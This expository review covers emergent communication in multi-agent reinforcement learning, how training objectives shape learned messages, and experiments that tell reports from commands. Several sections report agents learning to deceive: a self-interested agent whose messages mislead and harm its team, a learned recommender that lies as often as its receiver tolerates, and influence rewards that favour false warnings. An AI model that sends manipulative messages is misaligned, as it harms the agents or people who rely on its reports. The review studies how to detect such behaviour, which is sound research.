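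For learned messages, the comparison with silence is easier to defend than a test of honesty. An experimenter can run it, and it shows when a learning receiver would do better by ignoring the messages. Honesty is harder to define because the symbols have no meaning apart from how the agents use them. If A sends 0 on half of all trips and B knows this, a 0 means only that the doorway is blocked with probability 0.2, so the message isn't false. It becomes misleading when B interprets it by another rule, such as one learned from a more reliable partner.

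### A self-interested agent in a trained team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a team on a grid to maximise its total reward, with agents sending messages made of real numbers to others nearby. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one and trained it on its own reward while keeping the others' policies fixed. Finally, they let the team resume training.

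In the *coverage* task, six agents explore a grid, and an agent earns reward for entering a cell that no agent has visited. *Split coverage* is the same, but only cells on the right-hand side count. In *path planning*, each of sixteen agents earns reward for every step it spends on its own goal, and agents can block one another because a cell holds only one agent. The table gives the average return per agent.

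| Task | Agents | All cooperative | One self-interested, silent | One self-interested, sending | After the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Self-interested | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Self-interested | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Self-interested | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

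The self-interested agent more than doubled its return in coverage and path planning, and more than tripled it in split coverage, by sending messages. The team's return fell in every task. In coverage and path planning, its members did worse than a team trained without a communication channel, which scored 63.2 in coverage and 22.4 in path planning, so the messages in these two tasks count as manipulation even when the baseline is silence.

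Adding up the returns shows where the sender's gain came from. In split coverage, the six agents earned about 265 in total whether or not the self-interested agent could send messages, so its gain was almost exactly the team's loss. The total in coverage fell only from 339 to 332. In path planning it fell from 438 to 171, because the sender gained about 20 while each of the other fifteen lost about 19. (These totals are arithmetic on the published averages.)

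To see what the messages conveyed, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages, using only messages from cooperative agents. The reconstructions were accurate for the cooperative agents and false for the self-interested one. This shows only that the self-interested agent used a different code. But its receivers still interpreted messages by the old code, so their internal estimates of which cells the team had covered became wrong.

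Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent ignored the other agents' rewards, but nobody rewarded it for misleading them. When the agents were put in separate areas, so that there was nothing to compete for, its messages made no difference to anyone's performance. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes a different line of work, deceptive reinforcement learning, in which designers explicitly train agents to manipulate an observer's beliefs while doing a task.

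The training method gave this agent access to the other agents' networks, an advantage a real rival would rarely have. Each update traced the effect of the agent's messages through those networks to the other agents' actions, and strengthened whatever increased the agent's own reward. DIAL also sends a gradient through the receiver, but uses it to reduce the receiver's error.

Once the team could learn again, the manipulation stopped working, as the biologists' objection would predict. The self-interested agent got lower returns than when it sent no messages, although its returns varied widely between episodes. Blumenkamp and Prorok describe the team's recovery as complete. The team's average in coverage was still below the original team's (60.8 compared with 67.1), but a self-interested member had lowered the average to 58.6 even when it sent no messages. They leave the case where both sides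 keep learning to future work, so their results don't show whether an arms race would follow.

### Lies that a learning receiver will accept

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a sender and a receiver together. In its main example, a professor writes recommendation letters to a firm. One student in three is strong. The firm earns 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody. The professor earns 1 for every hire. The example has the same structure as the prosecutor's case, except that the professor isn't committed to a policy.

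If the professor recommends every strong student and a share x of the weak ones, the firm earns 1/3 − 2x/3 per student by following the letters, so it gains from them only if x is below ½. Lin and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how they trained the professor.

| How the professor learns | What happens | Professor earns | Firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own reward | The firm ignores the letters | 0 | 0 |
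| By DIAL, from the firm's reward | The letters are honest | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| From its own reward, with obedience constraints | The professor recommends almost half of the weak students | Just under 2/3 | Just above 0 |

(The payoffs are the theoretical values for each outcome; the paper shows its results as curves.)

A professor that gains from every hire has reason to recommend everyone. The firm would lose an average of 1/3 per student by following such letters, so when both agents are self-interested, they end up babbling: the letters carry no information and the firm ignores them. Training the professor to also account for how the firm's policy responds to its letters gave the same result.

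An *obedience constraint* requires that following a recommendation be at least as good for the receiver as any alternative:

Σₛ p(s) σ(a | s) [u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≥ 0,

where a is the recommended action and a′ any other. This is the condition for correlated equilibrium, with the state in place of the other player's action. It stopped the professor from lying so often that the firm would ignore the letters. A limit on lying therefore made the lies profitable. The two together earn 2/3 per student whether the professor is honest or not, so the lies only move reward from the firm to the professor.

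Lin and colleagues made the professor more honest by requiring a minimum gain for the firm. They measured honesty as the difference between how often strong and weak students get a given symbol, which is 1 for a fully honest professor and about ½ for one that lies as much as it can get away with. Honesty rose with the required gain until that gain reached 0.15, then levelled off.

They also argue that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's should send information instead of recommending actions. A receiver can only obey or ignore a recommendation, and it may stop listening altogether if it sometimes loses by obeying. The letter game can't test this idea, though, because it has just two symbols and two actions.

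In a larger game, the sender is rewarded when the receiver walks to a red apple, while the receiver is rewarded for reaching a green one, and only the sender can see both. The sender earned less when the receiver could see more, including where the green apple was. A receiver with its own information has less reason to act on a misleading message.

A receiver that looks ahead has another defence. The firm could refuse to hire anyone until the letters became more honest, even when hiring would bring slightly more reward now. This could work because the professor would rather get a reward of 1/3 by being honest than get nothing. But the firm would have to recognise that the professor adapts its policy to the firm's, and Lin and colleagues leave training such a receiver to future work.

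## Does the training objective decide what messages are for?

In the letter game, the professor became honest, lied as often as it could get away with, or babbled, depending on the objective that the experimenters gave it. Designers of cooperative agents also shape messages through the objective. Task reward alone often fails to produce a useful protocol, so they add a second term and train the agents to maximise

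J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] + βL,

where rₜ is the reward from the task, L scores some property of the messages, and β sets how much that score counts. With β = 0, only the task shapes the messages. With a larger β, agents may send messages that have the property even if it is of no use to anyone. A researcher who then finds the property in the trained agents has partly found what the designer put there.

### Describing what the sender sees

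In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, each agent's network turns its camera image o into 128 numbers, φ(o). An autoencoder compresses these numbers into a short string of symbols, which becomes the message, and then tries to rebuild them from it. Training minimises

‖φ(o) − φ̂(o)‖²,

where φ̂(o) is the reconstruction. Task reward trains the part of the agent that reads messages and chooses actions, but not the autoencoder's code. No gradient passes from one agent to another.

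The researchers used three tasks. In the first, two agents each see a photograph, and each must name the category of the other's photograph. In the second, two agents earn a reward of 1 if they open a red door before a blue one, and 0 if they open the blue door first. In the third, three agents search a grid for a goal and try to reach it in as few steps as possible. The table also includes agents trained with terms that Eccles and colleagues designed to encourage signalling and listening.

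| How the messages were trained | Photographs, reward | Doors, reward | Search, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Task reward alone | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Task reward plus Eccles and colleagues' terms | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

In another experiment, reward trained the messages through an extra network on top of the autoencoder's code. The agents then did worse on the photograph and door tasks, and about the same on the search task.

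The evidence about what the messages did is indirect. In the door task, the agent that went on to open the blue door became much more certain of its next action once the red door was open. It may have learned that the red door was open from a message or by seeing it, and nobody changed the messages to find out which. Even if a message was responsible, a report that the red door was open would have had the same effect as a command to open the blue door.

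Calling these messages reports raises another problem. Their effect on receivers doesn't explain why the sender keeps sending them, because the autoencoder would learn to describe its input even if nobody received the description. Reward does affect the messages indirectly, since it helps shape the network that produces φ. The receivers use the messages much as squirrels use the sound of a rattle to judge a snake's temperature. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to read descriptions, but not that task reward leads agents to send them.

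Describing everything can also be wasteful. Karten, Kailas and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* that agents easily satisfy objectives of this kind but still need many more samples to find a code that suits the task. In Chauhan and Bera's calculation, even the best reconstructing code lost 47% of the benefit of communication, so the loss can remain after training has found that code.

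### Predicting what comes next

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, score messages by how well they help to predict the future. Each message m is a weighted mixture of information from the team's observations. A separate network g takes an agent's previous observation o and the message, and predicts the agent's next observation o⁺. Training reduces the average of

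‖o⁺ − g(o, m)‖²

along with the usual error in the agents' estimates of reward.

The theorem behind this term is that H(o⁺ | o) ≥ H(o⁺ | o, m), so knowing the message can't increase the average uncertainty about the next observation. This is true of any message. The two sides are equal if m is random noise or depends only on o, which the predictor already has. A message can reduce this uncertainty only by adding something that o lacks, such as what a teammate sees. The theorem therefore allows for useful messages but doesn't show that training will find them.

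The term favours commands as well as reports about what lies ahead, because what robot B sees next depends on where B goes. If B always goes through the door when it receives a 1, then a 1 predicts the view from the other side, regardless of what A knew about the floor. An announcement of A's next move would also lower the error, provided B was about to see A make it.

Pina and colleagues tested the method in several games, including one in which four agents hunt two prey on a 7 × 7 grid. At least two agents are needed to catch a prey, and the team is penalized when one agent tries alone. With the two larger penalties, agents without messages failed and agents with the new method succeeded. Agents using CommNet, a 2016 method without a prediction term, also succeeded, so the term wasn't necessary for success in this game.

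To examine the term itself, Pina and colleagues compared messages from one successful episode with it and one without it. They didn't compare rewards. The numbers in the messages ranged from about −10 to 10 without the term and from about −4 to 4 with it, and their entropy fell from 2.065 to 1.279 for one agent. The researchers take this as a sign of less ambiguous messages, but the smaller range could account for the whole drop in entropy, because the entropy of continuous numbers depends on their scale. Dividing every number by 2.5 would lower it by ln 2.5 = 0.92 nats, more than the reported drop of 0.79, and a receiver could undo the change by multiplying by 2.5.

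In another of their tasks, which resembles the robots' door, two agents must pass through a corridor wide enough for only one. In a successful episode, one agent waited while the other crossed, and both agents' messages changed at every step. Pina and colleagues conclude that the agents took the messages into account. However, the messages would change at every step anyway, because the observations do, and the agents could have learned to cross in a fixed order without using the channel.

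Karten and colleagues also link messages to the future, but without training a network to predict it in detail. Their network scores how well a state and a message fit some later state. Training raises the score for states that did follow and lowers it for states picked at random. Another term limits how much the message reveals about what the sender knows, so the message should keep only what bears on the future. This avoids some of the unneeded detail in full descriptions, but it still can't distinguish a forecast from an order that makes the forecast come true.

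### Revealing what agents will do

A designer who wants agents to coordinate can reward messages that reveal actions. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this with a lower bound on mutual information,

I(A; M) ≥ E[ log q(a | m) ] + H(A),

where q is an additional network that guesses actions from messages. Training adjusts the messages to make the guesses more accurate, and the agents no longer need q once training ends.

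This nearly makes speaker consistency a training goal, so we would learn little from finding that it is high in these agents. Lowe and colleagues showed with their scrambled channel that messages can predict their senders' actions even when no receiver benefits.

The term favours commands as well as intention messages, although the researchers describe it as linking messages to their senders' actions. The network q predicts the whole team's actions from all the messages together. If A's message makes B turn left, B's turn becomes easier to predict, and the term rewards this too.

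The design of the receiver also limits what messages can do. An incoming message determines how much weight the receiver gives to each object in its own observation, and the receiver chooses its action based on the weighted mixture. A message can easily direct the receiver's attention to a red button, but it can convey a fact about something out of sight only through the weights on things the receiver can see.

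The main test was a grid game in which an agent can collect a diamond only while another agent stands on the button of the same colour. The method learned faster than the alternatives with two agents and won significantly more often with three. Removing the term slowed learning or reduced the share of wins in some tasks, which suggests that the term helped. But this may be because it gave the sender a steadier training signal than reward does, not because receivers needed to know what others would do. The researchers plotted the messages and found that they formed clusters, but didn't alter any to see how receivers would respond.

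### Rewarding influence

Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who devised speaker consistency, proposed rewarding agents for their causal influence on one another in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). For a message m from A to B, an influence reward can take the form

c(m) = Σₐ π(a | o, m) ln [ π(a | o, m) / π̄(a | o) ],

where o is B's observation and π is B's policy. The comparison policy π̄(a | o) is B's average response to all the messages it might have received in that situation, weighted by how common each one is. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between B's actual response and this average. If B ignores the messages, the two are the same and A earns nothing. In the earlier example, where B went left 90% of the time after one message and 10% after the other, each message earns 0.368 nats. Averaging c over messages gives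 a quantity of the same kind as CIC, so a high CIC in agents trained this way would not be independent evidence of communication.

To calculate this reward, A has to know how B would have responded to messages that A didn't send. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* notes that Jaques and colleagues' method allows independently trained agents to coordinate, but only if each agent has access to the other agents' policies or stays physically close to them.

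The formula omits B's reward, so A could learn to influence B without helping it. But if B learns only from its own task reward, A can stay influential only by sending messages that contain information B can use. Critics made the same argument against Krebs and Dawkins.

This reply is right about what B can lose, but it doesn't rule out influence that does B no good. In the earlier example, the doorway is blocked on one trip in ten, and a blockage delays B by ten minutes and a detour by two. Suppose B heeds every warning.

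| Share of trips on which A warns B | A's average influence reward | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (only true warnings) | 0.325 nats | 0.2 minutes |
| 30% | 0.611 nats | 0.6 minutes |
| 50% | 0.693 nats | 1.0 minute |

Under the example's rules, B would lose one minute per trip without any messages. As A adds false warnings, its influence, calculated from the formula, more than doubles, and B's benefit falls to nothing. If A added any more, B would do better to ignore the warnings, and A's influence would drop to zero. The influence reward therefore pushes A towards the highest rate of false warnings at which B still follows them. If A also shares B's task reward, that reward favours fewer false warnings, and the result depends on β. Whether the false warnings count as manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation.

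Influence can also be useless without being harmful. If B has two equally short routes to its goal, A can earn up to ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats by determining which one B takes, although B does equally well on either.

### Being informative and being heeded

Eccles and colleagues added one term for the sender and another for the receiver. The sender's term encourages mutual information between its message m and its history x,

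I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x).

This is high when the sender uses varied symbols overall but is predictable in each situation. The receiver's term encourages it to act differently with messages than it would without them.

The receiver's term rewards B for responding to a message even when the response doesn't help with the task, which weakens the reply to the objection about influence. If the term has enough weight, B may take a slightly longer route after a meaningless symbol just to earn the reward. A positive CIC in agents trained with such a term therefore doesn't show that they learned to listen because it helped with the task.

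The two terms encourage the sender to use different symbols in different situations and the receiver to respond to them, but neither specifies which response is right. In Treasure Hunt, the forced symbol led the collector to the tunnel that the symbol usually indicated. The terms may explain why the collector responded at all, but its choice of tunnel has to come from the reward for collecting treasure. Because Eccles and colleagues changed the messages and measured the response, their evidence about function is more direct than the evidence for the other methods in this section.

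*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* independently tests the same signalling and listening terms by comparing them with autoencoders. The terms raised the average reward from 0.174 to 0.729 in the door task, but only from 0.099 to 0.142 in the task with photographs, which was still close to guessing. The paper also reports that they need a lot of tuning for each task. Encouraging agents to signal and listen evidently doesn't always lead them to a very useful code.

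### Changing the receiver's values

Some designs let the sender influence the receiver's choice more directly. In multi-agent incentive communication, a method that Lei Yuan and colleagues published in 2022, messages bias the values that a teammate assigns to its own actions. According to *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each sender uses a model of its teammates to predict what they intend and writes a different message for each.

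A simple version shows how such a channel restricts what messages can do. Suppose A sends B one number m(a) for each action a, and B chooses the action with the highest Q(o, a) + m(a), where Q is B's own estimate. A can then recommend an action, but B can still choose a different one if Q is much higher for it.

But this channel can't solve the two-bit game, where agent 2 should choose action 2 when the bits match and action 1 when they differ. Let d(s₂) be how much agent 2's own estimates favour action 1 over action 2, and b(s₁) how much the message does. Agent 2 chooses action 1 when d + b is positive. To play perfectly, it needs d(0) + b(0) and d(1) + b(1) to be negative, and d(0) + b(1) and d(1) + b(0) to be positive. Both pairs add up to the same total, which can't be both negative and positive. For the channel to work, the sender would also need to know s₂, and then it could recommend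 the right action.

Agents with the ordinary channel solve this game because agent 2 can use s₁ as a fact and combine it with s₂. A channel that only adds to the receiver's values rules out such reports, whatever the reward. If agents with that channel send recommendations, the channel's design explains much of the result.

The published comparison provides little evidence of how these messages work in practice. Incentive communication did worse than the multi-task method in the diamond game, but the researchers attribute this to how it learned from successful episodes, and they didn't examine its messages.

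### A hierarchy of facts, not of orders

The clearest way to build in commands is to make some agents managers. *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier "feudal" methods, in which managers guide workers by sending them subgoals. These messages are commands by design because they name a goal without giving the reasons for it.

HiComm stands for "hierarchical communication". The hierarchy is in the agents' observations, and messages don't pass goals down a chain of managers. In one task, six agents attack a simulated company network with nine sections of 16 machines each, and every agent stores five facts about each machine. Agents exchange messages in three steps.

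1. The receiver produces a query based on what it has and hasn't observed, and selects a section of the network.
2. It selects a teammate and sends it the query and the section.
3. The teammate picks the machine in that section that best matches the query, and sends back the machine's address and its own five facts about it, unaltered.

The query works as a request for a report and the reply looks like one, but a message containing true facts can still serve another purpose. If the receiver learned to attack whichever machine the reply identified, the address alone would serve as an order, and the five facts could be irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues didn't change the facts while keeping the address the same, which would have tested this.

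An additional term steers the choices towards entries where the sender's recorded values exceed the receiver's. In the network task, higher values usually mean that the sender has learned more about a machine or gained more access to it. Zhao and colleagues then tested training the communication modules with only this term and the rest of the agent with task reward. The table gives the average reward for two learning algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO.

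| Communication | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,436 | 990 |
| Trained by the added term only | 1,331 | 864 |
| Trained by the added term and task reward | 1,527 | 1,941 |

With the added term alone, the agents did worse than agents with no messages. Telling a teammate something new evidently wasn't enough, and task reward had to help select what was worth telling. Every version kept the added term in some form, so the experiment doesn't show whether task reward alone would have been enough. The figures also lack margins of error.

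On the same task, agents trained with IPPO that broadcast autoencoded messages earned a reward of 1,603, more than the 1,527 of HiComm's agents. With MAPPO, they earned 1,543, less than HiComm's 1,941. They also completed fewer attacks than silent agents with both algorithms (169 compared with 246 for IPPO, and 165 compared with 232 for MAPPO). Zhao and colleagues explain that an autoencoder preserves whatever reduces its reconstruction error, which need not be what helps a teammate. The rewards only partly support this explanation, because agents with autoencoded messages earned more reward than silent agents with both algorithms.

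### Which functions came from the task?

We can attribute a message's function to task reward only if nothing else in the objective rewarded it. This rules out the descriptions that autoencoders send and the link between messages and actions in the multi-task method. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents are a less clear case, because their team earned extra reward when agents could predict each other's goals. Their experiment is stronger evidence that agents can develop a vocabulary for goals than that task reward alone would make them do so.

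Some earlier results meet this standard. Kajić and colleagues' agents shared a reward for reaching a goal, and their symbols came to stand for regions or routes. Cao and colleagues' prosocial negotiators were rewarded for the value of the final division, and one of them came to reveal its preferences to the other. The agents in both studies had a common interest, and their reward did not specify what a message should contain. Manipulation can also arise without the reward specifying it. Blumenkamp and Prorok rewarded their self-interested agent only for its own success at the task, and it learned to send messages that harmed the team. But its training traced the effects of messages through the other agents' networks, and it might not have learned the same messages from reward without that access.

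The standard applies separately to each aspect of a message. In Treasure Hunt, for example, the added terms encouraged the collectors to respond, but the task determined which tunnel they went to.

Task reward can also maintain a protocol that it failed to produce, as in Chauhan and Bera's runs that started with a trained receiver. A designer could similarly use an added term to get a protocol started, then reduce β to zero. If the messages kept affecting the receiver as before through long further training, task reward would explain why the agents kept sending them, even though the added term explained how they began. Zhao and colleagues' added term fades during training, but they don't report whether the messages had the same effect before and after it faded.

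## Which tests tell the functions apart?

To find out what a message is for, we have to change something that would affect reports, commands and coordination signals differently. Whenever messages and the environment appear to be linked, Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the environment and observing the message, then changing the message and observing the environment. A game with two bits is enough to show how this can separate reports from commands.

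### One task, two kinds of code

Robot A can see whether a parcel is at the north or the south end of a hall. Robot B stands in the middle and can't see the parcel, but it knows whether it is facing east or west, and A can see this too. A sends B one of two symbols, and B turns left or right. Both robots earn 1 if B ends up facing the parcel and 0 if it doesn't. (This game is an illustration, not a published experiment.)

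Let s be 1 if the parcel is to the north and 0 if it is to the south. Let c, the context, be 0 if B faces east and 1 if it faces west. The two bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we write 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn, the correct act is s ⊕ c. This is the *exclusive-or* of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. For example, if the parcel is to the north and B faces west, B must turn right, and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

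Foerster and colleagues' two-bit game follows a similar rule, but its sender sees only one of the bits, so it can't give commands. In half the states of Chen's game, the right act is also an exclusive-or, and c is again hidden from the sender. Robot A sees both bits, so it can use either kind of code.

- In the *report protocol*, A sends m = s, which amounts to "north" or "south". B combines this with its own heading and does m ⊕ c.
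- In the *command protocol*, A sends m = s ⊕ c, which amounts to "left" or "right". B does m without consulting its heading.

Each protocol also has a reversed version, with the two symbols swapped. These four codes are the only ones that always succeed, because for each heading A needs different symbols for north and south and can assign them in two ways, which gives 2 × 2 = 4.

| | Report protocol | Command protocol |
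|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 100% |
| Information in m about the act, once c is known | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information in m alone about s | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information in m about the act, averaged over contexts | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Success when A sees a false context | 100% | 0% |

Both protocols get the same reward, and the message has the same influence in each, since CIC with equal weight on the two symbols is one bit in both. Instantaneous coordination separates them because it pools all the contexts before comparing messages with actions. It would be zero for the report and one bit for the command. This pooling makes it a poor test of listening, but it is useful for detecting commands once another test has shown that B is listening.

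One robot has to work out the exclusive-or. B does this after receiving a report, whereas A does it before sending a command. Lewis's idea that the two kinds of signal differ in who deliberates therefore has a clear meaning here, even for networks that always do the same amount of computation.

B knows its heading, so it can recover s from either code's message. Chauhan and Bera's theory of optimal protocols treats the two codes as the same. It counts two protocols as one if renaming the symbols turns the first into the second, and it allows different names in each context that both agents can see. The report and command codes are identical when B faces east, and have their symbols swapped when B faces west. The choice of code doesn't affect what B can learn or earn as long as A and B agree about the heading, but it matters when they disagree.

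### A false context for the sender

Suppose an experimenter shows A a picture in which B faces the reverse of its true heading, which B itself still sees. Under the report protocol, A sends "north" when the parcel is to the north, and B turns correctly every time. Under the command protocol, A sends the turn that would be right for the false heading, so B turns away from the parcel every time. If the picture showed a random heading, B would turn correctly 100% of the time under the report protocol and 50% of the time under the command protocol.

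The false-context test is less sensitive than the information measures to how often each context occurs. If B faced east on 90% of rounds, the report would carry 0.53 bits about the act, and the command would carry the same amount about the parcel's location. Measurements from ordinary play would make each code look partly like the other. The test would still give 100% and 0% if the robots had learned to handle both headings.

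The reverse of this test keeps the message and changes the receiver's context. The experimenter records A's symbol, turns B round and then delivers the symbol. A receiver of reports turns the other way, while a receiver of commands makes the same turn as before. In the parcel game the two tests always give the same result, because a sender that reports can succeed every time only if the receiver takes its own heading into account. The results might differ for an imperfectly trained pair, and a single label for that pair's messages would then be misleading.

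*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a related method. It keeps the receiver's own input fixed and changes a fact that only the sender has, along with the correct answer. If the receiver's answer changes to match, the information must have come from the sender. This is good evidence of communication, but it can't distinguish reports from commands, because changing the fact changes both the right report and the right command.

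### One random symbol for both agents

The experimenter can test whether the two robots at the door use their symbol as a shared coin by replacing it with a random symbol and showing that to both. Robots that use it as a coin still get through without jamming, but if A has already decided and ignores the new symbol, success falls to 50%.

In the parcel game, a random symbol reduces success to 50% under both protocols, because it has no connection with where the parcel is.

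Robots that ignore the channel also pass this test. If A always goes first, a random symbol makes no difference. The experimenter therefore needs a second condition that changes only the symbol B sees. Robots that use the symbol as a coin flip then fail half the time, while robots that ignore it perform as before.

### The receiver's reward without the channel

None of these tests can detect manipulation, because they don't involve the agents' separate rewards and a false report can use the same kind of code as an honest one. To detect manipulation, we have to compare what the receiver earns with what it would earn if it ignored the channel.

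Suppose A now gains whenever B turns away from the parcel, and B obeys A's commands. Without messages, B can only guess and is right half the time. If A sends the wrong command in a fraction x of rounds, B is right in the other 1 − x. At x = 0.2, B is right in 80% of rounds, so it still does better by listening. At x = 0.6, B is right in only 40%, so A is manipulating B even when the baseline is no messages.

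The baseline should come from a receiver that learned to act without messages, not from a trained receiver with its messages blanked or one retrained with messages still available. At x = 0.6, retraining B with messages could teach it to do the opposite of each command and be right 60% of the time. That score would measure how well B could exploit A's lies, not how well it would do without messages.

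The result also depends on whether A retrains. If A's policy stays fixed and only B retrains, the comparison shows whether B would gain by ignoring this sender. If everyone retrains without a channel, as Lowe and colleagues advise for measuring the value of communication, the comparison shows whether B would be better off if the channel didn't exist. The two results can differ when other agents react to the channel, as the buyer of B's battery did. In both cases the experimenter should also check A's reward. If A also does worse with the channel, the agents have probably just learned a bad code.

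### Which test to run first

The table gives the result we expect for each function. For every row except the last, we assume that the agents depend on their messages to do well.

| Function | Change only the receiver's message | Show the sender a false context | Show both agents one random symbol | Receiver's reward, compared with no channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Success falls | No change | Success falls | Higher |
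| Command | Success falls | Success falls | Success falls | Higher |
| Shared coin | Success falls | No change | No change | Higher, or equal if a fixed habit would do as well |
| Announced intention | Success falls | Depends on whether the plan uses the context | Success falls if the sender ignores the symbol | Higher, or equal if a fixed habit would do as well |
| Any of these, used to manipulate | Varies | Varies | Varies | Lower, while the sender's is higher |
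| By-product signal | No change | No change | No change | Equal |

The tests are easiest to interpret in this order:

1. Change only the receiver's message, and follow its behaviour for long enough to catch delayed effects. If nothing changes, the message is probably a by-product signal and the other tests have nothing to explain.
2. Show both agents the same random symbol. If they still succeed, they were using the message as a shared coin.
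3. If they don't, show the sender a false context, then deliver an unchanged message to a receiver in a new context. Together these separate reports from commands.
4. If the agents have different rewards, compare the receiver's reward with the baseline, whatever the earlier tests showed.

The first step has to precede the false-context test because a by-product signal would pass that test as easily as a report would. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) also uses a fixed sequence of checks, with a verdict for each registered in advance, before making causal claims about a symbol. The last check is whether the agents have any other channel. Liu adds that showing that a symbol affects a receiver doesn't establish that the symbol has a meaning people could interpret.

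### One message, several jobs

With only two contexts, every perfect code in the parcel game is a pure report or a pure command. This is no longer true when the context has a second part. Suppose B's steering is crossed on half of all rounds, so that a left signal to its motors turns it right, and both robots know when it is crossed. There are now four contexts, and A can assign its symbols in two ways in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 perfect codes. These codes differ in how they are affected by false information about the heading and about the steering.

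| What the message amounts to | Number of codes | Success with false heading | Success with false steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The parcel is to the north" | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| "The parcel is on your left" | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| "Signal left" | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Location, adjusted for the steering only | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| A mixture that changes with the context | 8 | 50% | 50% |

"The parcel is on your left" is still a report, since B has to allow for its steering before acting. But an experimenter who tested only the heading would mistake it for a command. The oracle in Patel and colleagues' simulated house may have used this kind of code, because its messages depended on which way the navigator was facing. To show that a message is a command, an experimenter has to falsify, one at a time, every part of the context that is relevant to the receiver's action.

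Half of the sixteen perfect codes are mixtures that fit no simple description. If learning were equally likely to end at any of the sixteen, mixtures would be the most common result. Chen's simple learners reached interpretable codes about as often as equal chances would predict. Neural networks may favour more regular codes, because they tend to treat similar inputs alike, but this would need testing. Chauhan and Bera's agents learned codes that tracked both the goal's sector and the steering direction, so mixtures do seem to occur in practice.

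### Where the tests can mislead

If B had faced east throughout training, the report and command protocols would have been the same code. A symbol that meant "north" would also have meant "left", as in Lewis's game. An experimenter could still show A a robot facing west, but A's response would depend on how its network happened to handle an unfamiliar input. The result would be little evidence of whether the message had been a report or a command, because nothing in training had distinguished the two.

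When contexts do vary, the false-context test has the advantage of showing neither robot anything new. A has already seen every combination of parcel and heading, and B has seen every combination of heading and symbol. Only the mismatch between their observations is new, and neither robot can detect it from a single observation.

Replacement messages should be as familiar to the receiver as the originals. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), an audit of language-model agents, replaces a message with one of about the same length that the same sender produced for a different example. It also tries a message that the receiver generated for itself, which helps separate the benefit of a second agent from the benefit of extra computation. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, use a similar control with reinforcement learners. Their agents receive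 an echo of what they sent. In the control condition, the echo comes from the same agent in another episode, so the symbols are as common as before but unrelated to the current episode.

A longer task gives the agents time to correct mistakes. If A can send a new command at every step and sees B turning away from the parcel, it may reverse the command, and B will still arrive. The success rate would then stay near 100%, and the commands would look like reports. The experimenter can reduce this problem by recording B's first move after the false context as well as the final result, or by keeping the context false for the whole episode. In the second case, though, A may see B move in ways that don't fit the false context.

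The tests also describe the agents at only one point in training. A sender might begin with reports and switch to commands as it learns to predict what the receiver needs. An effect found at the end of training may therefore have appeared too late to explain why training reinforced sending messages. Repeating the tests on copies of the agents saved at different stages would show whether the effect was present while the code was forming.

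### Translating messages by the beliefs they cause

Another approach is to translate learned messages into human language. In *Translating Neuralese*, Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein describe a game in which two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. The cars might report their coordinates at every step, or only announce when they enter and leave the intersection. Their messages are lists of real numbers, so it's hard to tell which they are doing without a translation.

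Nobody has texts in both languages to learn from, so Andreas and colleagues compare the beliefs about the speaker's state, β(z, x_b), that messages give a listener in situation x_b. They measure how far apart the beliefs from two messages are:

q(z, z′) = E[ D( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average covers situations in which a speaker might send either message. The best translation of z is the human phrase with the lowest q. To find out when people use each phrase, the researchers recorded close to 400 driving games between pairs of people.

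*Translating Neuralese* could have matched messages that lead to the same behaviour instead of messages that produce the same belief. It shows the difference with a game in which a listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of a shape. The speaker's language has a name for each of three shapes, but the listener's has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. When the shape is a large hexagon, "many" gives the listener the more accurate belief but may lead it to pull the wrong lever. Matching by behaviour would choose "few" because it makes the listener pull the right lever, even though a hexagon doesn't have few sides by this standard.

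Andreas and colleagues chose beliefs because they wanted to help people understand the agents as well as work with them. They also proved that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the listener acts optimally on its beliefs, a translation with q no higher than D reduces reward by at most √(2D) on average. This limit is 0.2 when D = 0.02, but it reaches 1, the largest possible loss, when D = 0.5.

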